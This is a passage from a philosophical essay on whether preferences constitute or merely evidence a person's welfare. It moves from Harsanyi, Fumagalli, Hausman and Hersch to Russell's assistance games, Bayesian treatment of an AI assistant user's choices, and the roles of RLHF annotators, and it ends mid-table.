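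This is a good reason to think that a person's good must be able to matter to her, but a weaker reason to think that her preferences create it. Friendship might be good for human beings because of the kind of creature they are, and their ability to care about it might be part of what makes them that kind of creature. Harsanyi is answering T. M. Scanlon, who holds that people desire friendship because they understand that it is good for them. Harsanyi accepts that people usually desire things because they assume those things are good for them. But he says they know friends are good for them because friends meet a "psychological need for good fellowship and for emotional support", along with various desires and interests. He and Scanlon agree about what people want, but disagree about whether wanting it makes it good for them.

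### What happens to needs

In Harsanyi's account, things are good for people because people want them, and needs matter mainly as causes of those wants. People share much the same basic desires, including desires for health, security, freedom and close relationships, because they share biological and psychological needs. Their preferences vary far more. For example, two people who both want good work and a happy family may divide their time between the two very differently.

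A need therefore has no special standing on this view. *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* argues that utilitarians who measure welfare by happiness or by satisfied desires have no principled reason to treat a need differently from an equally strong desire.

Harsanyi measures strength by the risks people will take. Suppose Mr X pays $5 for a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000. Let U be the value to him of winning and D the cost to him of losing $5. If he thinks the ticket is worth buying, then

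(1/1,000) × U ≥ D, so U ≥ 1,000 × D

The prize is only 200 times the price in money, but it is worth at least 1,000 times as much to him. Harsanyi suggests that he may badly need a car and need the money for a deposit. His need then counts, but only because it is reflected in the risks he will take. By the same measure, someone who has risked his life to escape a government that barred him from university has shown that education matters enormously to him. Harsanyi would give high social priority to helping him, whether or not he needs a degree.

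Griffin's example of scholars who prefer a library extension to exercise equipment tests whether this is the right way to treat needs. The equipment would meet a need because it would serve their health, while the extension would satisfy an informed desire that depends on aims peculiar to scholars. Griffin thinks it would be odd to say that anyone is obliged to give them the equipment instead. He thinks the scholars should judge how their needs compare with the other things that make their lives go well.

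He is right about the case, but it is convincing largely because of its details. The scholars can go for a run instead of using exercise equipment, so their need for it is not vital by Wiggins's tests. If the choice were between a library and replacing water pipes that were poisoning them with lead, it would not be odd for whoever was paying to insist on the pipes. The scholars also bear the loss themselves. Suppose instead that one of them needs the equipment to recover from a stroke and thirty-nine want the library. A preference theorist who adds up satisfaction has to allow that enough moderate preferences can outweigh one strong one, which is close to how the planners of the London ring roads reasoned.

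Another explanation of why the scholars should get their library is that the decision belongs to them. We can respect a person's choice while thinking it is bad for her. The case therefore supports Frankfurt's point that needs do not always come first, but it leaves open whether needs matter only because of people's preferences.

### Preferences based on false beliefs

In another of Harsanyi's examples, Ron has a bad case of pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment and medicine B would be quite ineffective, but Ron believes B is best and asks for it. On the actual version, B seems better for him. On the informed version, A is better, because Ron would prefer it if he knew the medical facts.

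Some philosophers think the actual version can handle Ron too. Murphy (1999) argues that it can give a principled account of desires that rest on false beliefs, without appealing to what a person would want if fully informed. On one such account, which Fumagalli credits to Heathwood, getting B satisfies one of Ron's preferences but frustrates his weightier preference to recover. This seems right when a person mistakenly prefers something as a means to something else he wants. It helps less when better information would change what he wants for its own sake.

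One drawback of moving to informed preferences is that nobody can observe them directly. Harsanyi suggests inferring them from the person's other preferences and from what knowledgeable people value. He adds that an observer has to rely on her own best information, which may be wrong. If Ron's doctor is mistaken about the medicines, she will be mistaken about his informed preferences too. Ron himself will see no difference between his informed preferences and his actual ones. Perhaps partly for this reason, Harsanyi does not let the doctor force A on him. He would allow coercion only to prevent "utterly intolerable damage" to the person or serious damage to innocent bystanders, though he also thinks that nobody is obliged to buy an alcoholic another drink.

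### Preferences shaped by deprivation

People who have had few options often come to want little. A preference that has adjusted to poor circumstances is called adaptive, and it is a problem for the theory because it is easy to satisfy. If a woman who was never allowed to go to school no longer wants to, the version of the theory based on actual preferences implies that keeping her out does not make her worse off.

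The obvious remedy is to consider what people would prefer if they were better informed. Harsanyi observes that people form most habits after trying very few alternatives. A man may drink coffee every morning because he has always enjoyed it, without having compared it with other drinks, so his habit is poor evidence of his informed preference. The woman might likewise want an education if she knew what it offered.

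But she might know what education offers and still not want it. She may have met educated women, understood what they gained and concluded that such a life is not for people like her. Her preference is then informed, and it may also be consistent.

Harsanyi's discussion of caviar suggests how he might answer. Griffin had described someone who dislikes caviar but would love it after training his palate. Harsanyi replies that this person's informed preferences favour eating caviar with a trained palate but not with an untrained one. Similarly, education might be worth a great deal to the woman once she cared about it. Harsanyi also describes a lonely man who sees that his life would be richer with friends and deliberately learns to value them for their own sake. A preference theorist can recommend such a change if the person would want to make it when informed.

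If she would not want schooling even when she was informed and her preferences were consistent, a preference theorist has to accept that staying out of school is no worse for her, or else call her preference defective for some other reason. Someone who thinks that literacy is good for people, or that they need it, can say that she has lost something. This is the hardest of the objections to answer, because injustice distorted her preference, and facts and logic may not undo the distortion.

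### Preferences about other people's lives

In Derek Parfit's example, you meet a sick stranger on a train and come to want the stranger to be cured. If the cure comes years later and you never hear of it, it is hard to believe that your life has gone better. Griffin makes the same point about people in the twenty-fifth century. Any decent person wants them to flourish, but if they do, that will not improve our lives in retrospect.

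Harsanyi doubts that the theory needs a special rule for preferences about remote matters, because sensible people give such matters very low priority. But some people care more about a distant cause than about their own comfort, and we admire them for it because we think they are giving something up.

Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, has a better answer. He points out that people desire things for someone's sake. A father can want his daughter to win a prize for her sake or for his own, and the two desires can have the same object and the same strength. Barrett therefore describes a desire by four things instead of the usual three:

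D(A, x, s, t): person A desires that x happen, with strength s, for the sake of t

He proposes that something is good for A to the extent that A desires it for A's own sake. On this view, the stranger's cure isn't good for you, because you want it for the stranger's sake. Nor is her sister's recovery good for Mara, unless she also wants it for her own sake.

Defining a person's good by what she wants "for her own sake" may seem circular if that only means "for her own good". Barrett replies that the target of a desire is a basic feature of it, which we recognise in the father's case without first having a theory of welfare. His solution is plausible, and it leaves a preference theorist free to answer the other objections however seems best.

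Adding up many people's preferences raises a related problem. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that counting preferences that express pure concern for others means counting some people's welfare more than once. If ten friends want Ben to be happy, his happiness counts once for him and once for each friend, while the happiness of a man with no friends counts only once. The paper concludes that Harsanyi's own reasons for moving from actual to informed preferences also support moving from informed preferences to happiness.

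### Whether "ideal" conditions assume what is good

John Rawls described a man whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in various lawns. Griffin discusses the example in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (1998). The man knows that nobody is interested and that the information is useless, and he makes no error of logic, but he still wants to count. It is hard to believe that fulfilling this desire improves his life, except by sparing him the anxiety of not counting.

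Griffin infers that "informed" has to mean more than this. He suggests that desires might count only if people form them "in proper appreciation of the nature of their object". But then the object matters much more than the fact that anyone wants it. So although Griffin starts from desires, he ends up close to the view many philosophers go on to adopt, that well-being consists in having certain good things, such as accomplishment, knowledge and deep personal relations.

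Harsanyi keeps the preference view by denying that the grass-counter genuinely prefers to count grass. He compares the grass-counter to people who wash their hands compulsively, and says that the more pointless a behaviour looks, the more likely it is to come from a psychological disturbance. That may often be true, but calling a behaviour pointless is a judgment about what is worth doing, and Harsanyi had promised to use no standard except the person's own preferences.

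Economists have made a similar complaint about ideal preferences. Ben McQuillin and Robert Sugden call complete information and unlimited cognition "inescapably normative", because an analyst needs some idea of what matters before deciding which facts and abilities to include. If complete information included the true theory of welfare, defining welfare by ideal preferences would be uninformative. Other critics doubt that the preferences of a person's all-knowing self would bear on the good of her ordinary self. Some defenders reply that we should ask what the all-knowing self would want for the ordinary self rather than for herself. That deals with part of the problem, but the ordinary person may still wonder why she should take advice from someone so unlike her.

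### Fumagalli's defence of informed preferences

Fumagalli thinks these criticisms damage the actual and ideal versions but that the informed version survives. The informed version requires accurate information about the options and reasonable consistency, both of which can come in degrees. He defends it against five objections, about whether people have informed preferences, whether anyone can find out what they are, whether satisfying them constitutes welfare, what "preference" means, and whether some other concept would work better.

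Sugden and others object that the theory assumes a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each of us. Fumagalli answers with the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's method, which doesn't assume such an agent. They call one option unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If Mara never calls her sister when she could talk to the assistant, then by this standard talking to the assistant is better for her. If she calls her sister in the afternoon but talks to the assistant at midnight, the method ranks neither option above the other, unless one of the choices rests on a demonstrable mistake, such as a belief that her sister was asleep.

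The critics also say that analysts cannot reconstruct informed preferences from people's inconsistent choices. Fumagalli grants that analysts sometimes fail, but thinks that choices are rarely so inconsistent that analysts can recover no preferences from them. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap and end up with the option she started with and less money. Experiments suggest that people who notice such a cycle are willing to revise their choices. Analysts can also track people's eyes to see whether they looked at all the options, and ask factual questions to check that they understood them. Where the evidence conflicts, a range of values may be enough. If someone would pay $8 for a thing described one way and $12 for it described another, its value to her plausibly lies between the two.

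The third and central objection comes from Richard Kraut and Daniel Hausman, who deny that a preference can make something good, however well informed it is. Hausman and Michael McPherson write that preferring x to y does not make x better for someone "no matter what conditions one imposes" on her preferences. Fumagalli gives two replies. First, a preference theorist does not have to list everything that is good for people. She can accept that friendship and health are good in themselves, and explain this by the more fundamental fact that satisfying informed preferences constitutes welfare. Second, satisfying such preferences can plausibly be taken to constitute welfare. Philosophers dispute some cases, such as the stranger on the train, but agree on many others, and every theory of welfare has contested cases.

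The first reply shows that the theory is coherent, which Kraut and Hausman could grant. The second gives little reason to accept the theory over its rival, because both readings predict the undisputed cases. If well-informed people usually prefer what is good for them, satisfying their preferences and doing them good will usually coincide, whichever explains the other. The readings' predictions differ only in cases like the grass-counter and the woman who does not want to go to school, which Fumagalli regards as contested or mentions only in passing. Both people could meet his conditions of information and consistency, and their choices would count as unambiguous under Bernheim and Rangel's method.

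Fumagalli's wording also sometimes fits the evidential reading better than his own. He defends the information and consistency conditions by arguing that satisfying preferences that meet them tends to bring people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs". It is odd to say that satisfying those preferences tends to produce welfare if welfare consists in satisfying them. He might mean that informed choices better serve the person's own goals, but then he needs a reason to think that reaching those goals is what makes her life go well.

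He is more persuasive when he raises the same problem for those who, like Hausman, treat preferences as evidence of welfare. He argues that they have to say what welfare is, because we need some idea of it to know whether a preference is good evidence.

### Russell's principles for beneficial machines

The theory reached AI through economics. Early economists used "utility" to mean happiness. As Harsanyi recounts, their successors came to treat it as a convenient way of representing preferences, so maximising utility meant choosing what one ranked highest. AI researchers adopted this picture of rational choice, except that the designers supplied the machine's objective.

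The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, argues that this is unworkable outside the laboratory, because designers can seldom state an objective completely and correctly. He proposes three principles instead, which in substance are these:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
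3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

The first principle makes satisfying people's preferences the goal, and the third treats their behaviour as evidence of those preferences. Russell formalises this idea in assistance games, in which a person and a robot act together. The robot's task is to maximise the person's payoff, but only the person knows what that payoff is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible payoff function and revises these probabilities as it watches the person act.

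The uncertainty gives the robot a reason to defer. Suppose Mara's assistant is considering sending her sister a message for her. It estimates a 60% chance that she would welcome this, which would be worth 10 to her, and a 40% chance that she would hate it, which would be worth −20. Sending the message without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the assistant proposes the message and lets her stop it, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she will block the message whenever she would hate it. Russell reports a result based on a similar calculation, that a robot uncertain about a person's preferences never loses, in expectation, by letting her switch it off. The example assumes that Mara knows what she prefers and answers accordingly.

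Russell's design therefore treats a person's behavior as evidence of her preferences, and apparently treats those preferences as constituting what is good for her. Mara's "no" is evidence that she does not want the message sent. Once the assistant is certain of that, it has no reason to ask whether the message would have been good for her, because its objective includes nothing beyond her preferences. If its objective were her well-being, her answer would also be evidence of what is good for her, and the assistant could be sure what she wanted but still unsure what to do.

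Russell (2019) defines beneficial machines as those whose actions can be expected to achieve our objectives. This sounds like the preference theory, but an objective for machines is not a theory of welfare. Russell argues that people are entitled to pursue their own objectives and machines are not. Someone could accept that argument, and build machines that serve preferences, while believing that people are often wrong about their own good. Russell says that technology should respond to "human values and needs, whatever they are", but he states his principles in terms of preferences alone and does not explain why preferences should stand in for values and needs.

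He also leaves open which preferences count. Researchers have extended assistance games to people who act imperfectly or do not know their own preferences, which brings the goal closer to Harsanyi's informed preferences than to people's actual choices. But a machine that attributes some of Mara's late nights to error needs a standard for what counts as an error. Fumagalli's conditions would supply one if an error means that she lacked information or contradicted herself. But if the machine counts the late nights as errors because they are bad for her, it is already using a view of her good that did not come from her preferences.

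## The view that needs and preferences are only evidence

Economists who advise governments have the same difficulty as Russell's machine. They can find out what people choose, but they need a reason to think that what people choose is good for them. In cost-benefit analysis, officials ask how much people would pay for something, such as a new railway, and treat the sum as a sign of how strongly people prefer it. They then treat the satisfaction of preferences as a measure of welfare. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) accept that this last step looks mistaken. People do not always have their own interests in mind, and when they do, false beliefs may lead them to prefer what is worse for them. So welfare cannot simply be preference satisfaction. But Hausman and McPherson argue that economists need preferences only as evidence of welfare, and that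 preferences provide this evidence when people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well.

### When a preference is good evidence

Hausman went on to develop the account in his own work. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out the three conditions under which, according to Hausman, a choice is evidence of what is good for the person who makes it:

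1. She has true beliefs about the options open to her.
2. She is a competent judge of what contributes to her well-being.
3. She is aiming at her own well-being when she chooses.

Hersch illustrates the conditions with a drink that contains arsenic. A woman who knows that the drink would kill her, judges competently that dying would be bad for her, and is looking after herself will not drink it. But she might drink it because she has never heard of arsenic, or because she is so distressed that she wrongly thinks death would be good for her. She might also drink it with full knowledge of the harm, because only her death would convince the authorities that the same poison is in the water supply of millions of people. Her choice does not indicate that the drink is good for her in any of these cases.

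The conditions deal well with several cases that trouble the preference theory. If you want a stranger on a train to recover, you are not aiming at your own good, so your preference is no evidence that the recovery would benefit you. Ron's request for the useless medicine rests on a false belief. Hausman can say that the grass-counter and the woman who does not want to go to school are poor judges of their own good, so what they want is weak evidence of it. But he needs some way to tell that they are poor judges.

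Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, accepts that if the best reason for satisfying preferences is that they are good evidence of what will benefit people, there is little reason to satisfy them when they are not good evidence. Many economists would find this uncomfortable. It follows directly from the evidential reading as a claim about welfare, but it seems too strong as a general claim about how to treat people. We usually have a reason to let adults make their own mistakes, and governments may also have a democratic reason to do what the people who elected them want, a reason Hersch mentions but sets aside.

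### Platitudes in place of a theory

Philosophers still disagree about what welfare is, and officials have to make decisions before that is settled. One attraction of the evidential account is that it should work whichever theory is true, because what counts as judging welfare competently depends on the theory. If welfare is pleasure, someone who judges her own welfare competently will be good at predicting what she will enjoy, and will choose it if she is looking after herself. If welfare consists in friendship, knowledge and achievement, she will be good at recognising those and will choose them.

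That flexibility also makes the central claim close to trivial, since people who know what is good for them and are trying to get it will tend to choose it. The interesting questions are how often people meet those conditions, and how an observer could find out without already knowing what welfare is. Hausman concedes that an economist with no notion of what is good for people cannot treat their preferences as evidence of it. He answers that economists can rely on platitudes, such as that enjoyment makes people better off and illness makes them worse off.

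Hersch takes a platitude to be something people commonly agree is good or bad for a person, other things being equal. For instance, it is a platitude that a weekend of recreation is better for people than a weekend of work. This remains a platitude even if someone would earn an extra million dollars by working that weekend. In principle, anyone can discover the platitudes by asking enough people. Hersch leaves open whose agreement matters and how much is enough. This could be a serious gap, because a community may agree on something unjust. Miller's test for needs had the same problem.

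If platitudes settle whether people are choosing well, officials could also consult the platitudes directly, without studying choices. Hersch suggests, charitably, that platitudes cover only the obvious cases, and that officials use these to learn in which kinds of situations people choose well. They can then rely on people's choices in similar situations that no platitude covers. His two examples are whether to make school uniforms from cotton or polyester and whether to require people to have health insurance.

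People used thermometers in much the same way before physicists understood heat. They marked the level of the liquid in melting ice and in boiling water, which anyone could recognise without a theory, and trusted the readings in between. How far we can trust the method for choices depends on how similar the new case is to the old ones. Parents have worn both cotton and polyester, so their choice of uniform resembles many everyday choices that people make well. Health insurance involves rare events, complicated terms and costs that may arrive decades later, so people's choices about it are much less likely to be good evidence.

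### How reliable preferences are

Sarch, in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015), accepts for the sake of argument that preferences are evidence of welfare and asks how good the evidence is. He thinks Hausman and McPherson still have to show either that people's self-interested preferences are sufficiently reliable or that they are in some other sense the best evidence available. These standards are different, because a witness who is right 60% of the time may be the best available and still not be good enough to convict on, while a reliable witness may be unnecessary if there is a recording.

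Fumagalli thinks the evidential account needs a theory of welfare after all, because one would normally show that preferences are reliable by comparing them with welfare itself. He also thinks the account applies to rather few cases. Hausman has acknowledged that the conditions, taken together, "are often not met", and when people fail to meet them, or nobody can tell whether they do, the account gives officials no guidance. Fumagalli does not reject the account where the conditions plainly hold, but he thinks its neutrality between theories of welfare greatly limits its usefulness.

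Findings in behavioural economics make the problem worse. Economists who equated welfare with preference satisfaction could let individuals determine what makes them better or worse off. Hausman (2022), in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare*, holds that these findings undermine this deference. People often work out what they prefer only when they have to choose, and irrelevant features of the situation affect the result. They may value a coffee mug twice as much once somebody has given it to them. Many employees join a pension scheme if their firm enrols them automatically but don't join if they have to sign up.

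Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, gives the example of officials who might nudge Nancy towards option x or option y, making that option easier to take without ruling out the others. She may judge that x was better for her if they nudge her towards x, and that y was better if they nudge her towards y. Her satisfaction afterwards therefore does not show which was really better. Hausman concludes that people's approval of a nudge is only evidence that it helped them.

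Hausman thinks officials can instead rely on prudential rules of thumb, which serve much the same purpose as the platitudes. His friend Mary, a borderline diabetic, eats two helpings of chocolate mousse and regrets it the next morning. Economists might try to show that this was a mistake by looking for Mary's "true" preference, but Hausman doubts that she has one. He would rather say that eating so much mousse could be expected to harm her, given what is generally good for people. Cafeteria managers can use the same reasoning when they decide to put fruit where customers will see it first. They need to know only that fruit is healthier than mousse, that health is good for people, and that eating mousse instead has no other benefit of general importance.

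This is a sensible policy for cafeterias, and it partly answers Fumagalli, because nobody needs a theory of welfare to know that diabetic comas are bad. But Hausman's claim that mousse has no other important benefit is harder to justify than it seems, because people enjoy mousse, and one of his own platitudes is that enjoyment contributes to well-being. He presumably thinks that the pleasure is small compared with the risk to health. Most people would agree about Mary, but a healthy man of eighty who loves puddings might reasonably weigh the two differently. It is a platitude that pleasure and health are both good, but no platitude settles how much of one is worth how much of the other. Hausman admits that his rules avoid the hard questions about what well-being consists of. He defends them only for interventions that people can easily ignore, and he regards them as a questionable basis for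 coercion.

His rules of thumb also reduce the role of preferences. In the 2009 argument, preferences were the evidence, and officials only needed to check that people met the conditions. In the cafeteria, the evidence comes from general facts about diet and health, which count against what many customers would have picked.

### When measures disagree

Governments can now choose between many measures of how people are doing. Some ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. Others have people reconstruct the previous day and rate how they felt during each part of it. Others are objective, such as life expectancy, calorie intake and literacy. Hersch's main objection is that Hausman's argument supports using all of these as evidence of welfare just as well as it supports using choices. People are often competent to say how their own lives are going, so a satisfaction survey is often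 good evidence of welfare, and we can use platitudes to tell when it is not.

Psychologists have found many cases where people's reports of their own happiness are misleading. In one series of experiments, people reported being happier with their lives as a whole after finding a dime on a photocopier, receiving a chocolate bar or sitting in a pleasant room, and after the German football team won a championship match. Nobody thinks that a dime makes a life noticeably better, so these surveys were misleading. But choices can mislead officials too, so these findings give them no general reason to prefer choices to surveys as evidence.

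Officials' choice of measure matters because the measures can disagree, and Hersch describes two cases where they do. The economist Richard Easterlin found that income and happiness are much less closely correlated across countries, and over time, than among people within one country. Other economists dispute the finding, and Easterlin has defended it. If he is right, a government that measures welfare by income will give economic growth far higher priority than one that measures it by life satisfaction.

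The other case concerns pain. Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman asked patients to rate their pain during a colonoscopy and to evaluate the procedure afterwards. How long it had lasted made almost no difference to their later evaluations (the correlation was 0.03). The average of the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes mattered much more (0.67). Suppose, with invented figures, that a patient's pain peaks at 8 on a ten-point scale and averages 7 over the last three minutes, which gives an average of 7.5. If the doctor prolongs the procedure by five minutes at a pain level of 2, that average falls to 5. The longer procedure includes all the pain of the shorter one and five more minutes of mild pain, yet the patient will probably remember it as less bad and prefer it.

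If the doctor goes by her preference, the longer procedure is better for her, but if he adds up her pain minute by minute, the shorter one is. Hersch thinks the evidential account cannot settle this. I think the platitude that pointless pain is bad for people partly settles it, since a patient who has forgotten how long the pain lasted is not a very competent judge. But the added minutes may not be pointless if they leave her with a better memory and less fear of the next examination. Theories of welfare disagree on questions like whether a better memory is worth five minutes of pain.

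Platitudes settle the obvious cases, where every reasonable measure agrees, but officials mostly need help with the others. Similarly, two thermometers filled with different liquids can agree in melting ice and in boiling water and still differ at the temperatures in between.

Before Hersch wrote, Hausman (2010) had argued in *Hedonism and Welfare Economics* that economists do better to measure welfare by preference satisfaction than by happiness, because "happiness" is ambiguous and there are serious objections to identifying it with welfare. He also criticises Kahneman's proposal that welfare is the sum of momentary pleasures. These arguments may well be right, but some of them are about what welfare is, so anyone who uses them against a rival measure is no longer neutral on that question. Hersch allows that preferences might have practical advantages, such as being easier to measure or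 showing more respect for people's autonomy, but neither advantage makes them more accurate.

He concludes that governments have to adopt a theory of welfare, choose a measure on practical grounds, or give up trying to promote welfare. In *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, he proposes a compromise that treats well-being, for policy purposes, as experiences that people endorse and that are not based on illusion. He does not claim that this is the true theory, but he thinks people who disagree about the true theory could accept it as good enough for choosing policies.

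Hersch's objection is a serious problem for economists who want to use only preferences, but much less of a problem for the evidential reading itself. Someone who treats preferences as evidence should expect other evidence to exist and sometimes to conflict with them, just as medical tests can conflict with each other. But the objection does show that she cannot weigh the conflicting evidence without saying something about what it is evidence of.

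### Wanting as the appearance of good

Some philosophers, including Dennis Stampe and later Graham Oddie, hold that to want something is for it to appear good, so the desire is itself evidence of value. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, contrast this view with the more common one that a desire is just a state that moves people to act. If Oddie is right, Mara's wish to see her sister gives her some reason to believe that doing so would be good, a little as seeing rain gives her reason to believe that it is raining.

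An appearance is different from a belief. A straight stick looks bent in water even to someone who knows it is straight. Similarly, a cigarette can still look good to Jack, the smoker who has decided to quit, although he firmly believes it is bad for him. His craving is then misleading evidence, and he is right to discount it.

The main argument for the view comes from an example of Warren Quinn's. A man tends to turn on every radio he comes across, though he does not enjoy it, does not want to hear music or the news, and sees nothing good in it. Quinn thinks, and Oddie agrees, that this man does not really want to turn on radios and only has an odd disposition to do it. If that is right, wanting something involves seeing some good in it.

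Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker reply that the man would be no easier to understand if turning on radios did appear good to him, since we would then wonder why it did. They also describe ordinary desires that seem to involve no appearance of good. Someone may want to tell a joke while knowing it would be bad to tell it, or want to go to the kitchen for a drink without representing this as good in any way. Oddie can deal with the joke as he would with the bent stick, by saying that telling it looks good to a person who believes it is bad. The trip to the kitchen is harder for him to explain. He could say that it looks good in some faint, unnoticed way, but it is hard to see how anyone could test that claim.

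The greatest difficulty for the evidential reading, though, would remain even if Oddie were right about every desire. Appearances are good evidence only if things tend to appear a certain way because they are that way. We trust our eyes partly because we can check them by touch, and because we know roughly how light from the stick reaches the eye. It is much less clear how a thing's goodness could cause people to want it, and some philosophers argue that evolution shaped our desires to help our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they wanted what was good. A desire also need not present its object as good for the person who has it. When you want the stranger on the train to recover, his recovery appears good, but not good for you. At most, then, Oddie's view makes a desire evidence that something is good in some way, and we still need Hausman's condition about aiming at one's own well-being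 to draw conclusions about the person's welfare.

Daniel Friedrich's related account brings desire closer to need. He thinks that wanting a cup of coffee involves a distinctive feeling that one needs it and must have it. This matches how strong desires feel, but the feeling and the need can occur separately. Addicts feel they need things they don't, and someone who is slowly becoming anaemic needs iron but may feel no desire for anything that contains it.

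### Mara's conversations as evidence

If preferences are evidence, a system can handle them with Bayes's rule, which says how much a new observation should change the probability of a hypothesis. Let S be the hypothesis that the nightly conversations serve Mara's good, and let E be something the system observes. Then

P(S given E) = P(E given S) × P(S) / [P(E given S) × P(S) + P(E given not-S) × P(not-S)]

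All the figures that follow are invented. Suppose the system starts with no idea whether the conversations are good for Mara, so that P(S) = 0.5. It then observes that she comes back every night. If the conversations serve her, there is a 0.8 chance that she would do this. But if they do not serve her, and are only a habit or a way of putting off sleep, the chance is also 0.8. The result is

0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.5

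The system has learned nothing about Mara's good, and it would learn nothing from a hundred more nights if each is equally likely on both hypotheses. Nancy's approval is uninformative for the same reason, since she would approve of whichever option the officials chose for her.

One evening Mara says that she would rather be seeing her friends. Suppose that, given her nightly use, there is a 0.2 chance that she would say this if the conversations serve her and a 0.6 chance if they do not. Then

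0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25

One remark has changed the system's probabilities more than months of conversations did, because the remark is three times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other.

Hausman's conditions affect the result by changing these two figures. Suppose there is an even chance that Mara would say she would rather see her friends only because she thinks people ought to feel that way, and that if so, she is as likely as not to say it, whether or not the conversations serve her. The chance of the remark is then 0.35 if the conversations serve her (half of 0.2 plus half of 0.5) and 0.55 if they do not. The probability that they serve her falls only to about 0.39. The less likely it is that Mara is speaking sincerely and judging well, the less her remark should change the system's estimate.

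A system built on a constitutive reading might have stopped at the first observation. On the simplest version of the preference theory, what is good for Mara is what she actually prefers, and every night she chooses the assistant over her other options. If her choices show what she prefers, then the conversations are good for her. Her remark might lead the system to doubt that it had identified her preference correctly, but it would have no reason to look for such a remark.

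A system that aimed at her *informed* preferences would have to look further, because her habit does not show what she would prefer after thinking it over with accurate information. It could use the same arithmetic, with S as the hypothesis that she would prefer the conversations under those conditions. Bayes's rule is therefore compatible with both readings. As with Russell's assistant, they diverge only once the system is certain of what Mara would prefer.

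Fumagalli's objection still applies, because someone has to supply the figures 0.2 and 0.6, and they depend on what it means for a conversation to serve Mara. If welfare is pleasure, a person whose evenings are pleasant might seldom say that she would rather be elsewhere. If welfare is having close friends, a person who loved every minute of the conversations might still say so, and the conversations might be doing her no good. Engineers can estimate such figures from cases in which they know who benefited, but they need a way to find that out. Platitudes will settle some cases. For the rest, whoever labels the data will be using a theory of welfare, even if they have none in mind.

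### Needs as evidence

Hausman and McPherson wrote about preferences, but one can extend their approach to needs. On this view, an unmet need is evidence, often strong, that someone's life is going worse than it could. On Wiggins's account, a categorical need already implies that the person will be harmed without the thing needed, so the harm is not what the need is evidence of. We can still be uncertain how the person's life is going as a whole, and whether meeting the need would improve it. Someone can badly lack one thing and still be living well overall, as Mara may be during her year with the book.

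A need may often be a better sign of what is good for someone than a choice is, because it does not depend on Hausman's conditions. A sailor with scurvy needs vitamin C even if he has never heard of it, judges his own interests badly and is thinking only of his shipmates. Any one of these would make his choice of rations poor evidence of what is good for him, but the state of his gums would still be excellent evidence.

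The difference is greatest for people who have adapted to hardship. Hersch takes from Amartya Sen the examples of a beggar, a landless labourer and a subjugated housewife who are all satisfied with their lives. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an official starts with a probability of 0.5 that the labourer's life is going well. The labourer says he is content. Because people adapt, he would say this with a probability of 0.7 if his life were going well and 0.6 if it were going badly, so the official's probability rises only to 0.54. Suppose the official instead weighs him and finds that he is seriously underweight. If the chance of this is 0.1 for someone whose life is going well and 0.6 for someone whose life is going badly, the official's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.14.

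Theories of welfare also disagree less about basic needs than about most other things. Hunger is unpleasant, nearly everyone wants to avoid it, and it interferes with almost everything on philosophers' lists of good things. An official who treats hunger as a sign that a life is going badly can therefore stay neutral between the theories for longer than one who relies on people's choices of pension or career. If, as Hersch objects, the evidential account supports using calorie intake and life expectancy as strongly as it supports using choices, that is a problem for economists who want to use choices alone, but it strengthens the case for using needs.

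There are two reasons to be cautious about relying on needs. First, facts about needs usually come from what is true of most people, and Hausman says his own rules of thumb apply broadly but not to everyone. Isolation harms most people, but it may not be harming Mara, and her own choices are at least evidence about her in particular. Second, needs are little help in judging what is better for people who already have enough. Peter had to choose between mathematics and history, and he needed neither. What he preferred after thinking about it was probably the best evidence available of which would be better for him.

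## The view that people's judgements also carry authority

Suppose Peter chose to study history but would have been happier as a mathematician. His choice was poor evidence of what was good for him, but his tutors would still have been wrong to enrol him in mathematics, because the decision was his. Judgements can carry this authority even when they are mistaken. Several writers on AI therefore think that the choice between evidence and constitution is too narrow, and also ask who has the standing to decide.

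### Three roles for the people who rate outputs

Coyne describes three roles that annotators could have when they rank a model's outputs in RLHF, which developers rarely distinguish. On the extension model, annotators stand in for designers who have no time to judge every output. They should answer as the designers would, and a designer who disagrees can overrule them. On the evidence model, annotators know something the designers do not, such as whether an output is accurate or how their community would react to it. On the authority model, annotators decide, and the designers have a reason to follow the decision even if they think it is wrong.

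Evidence gives designers a reason to believe something, and its force depends on what the annotators say and how well they track the facts, whereas authority gives designers a reason to act, and its force depends on who the annotators are. Coyne draws here on David Enoch's *Giving Practical Reasons*, which opens with an example. You have no reason to read Enoch's mediocre draft on a topic that does not interest you until he asks you to, and his request gives you a reason without telling you anything new about the draft. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, contrasts this with facts that only trigger a reason people already had. A price rise, for example, gives you a reason to buy less only because you already needed to keep enough money for the rent. A sceptic could say that requests work the same way, by triggering a standing reason to help people who ask. Coyne can accept much of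 this, since he thinks that norms such as consent, fairness and democratic representation explain why some people have authority over others.

A single annotator has no such authority. Coyne suggests that a group of annotators could acquire it if they were a random or representative sample of the population and the developers agreed to be bound by their judgements, as a government agrees not to interfere with an independent agency it has set up. One objection is that developers usually ask annotators which output is more harmful, which sounds like a question of fact. Coyne replies that many cases are so open-ended that answering amounts to making a decision. This is plausible when developers ask only which output people prefer, but less plausible when they ask about harm, because a question of fact can be hard to answer without becoming a matter for decision.

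The roles have different practical implications:

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about a community's views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
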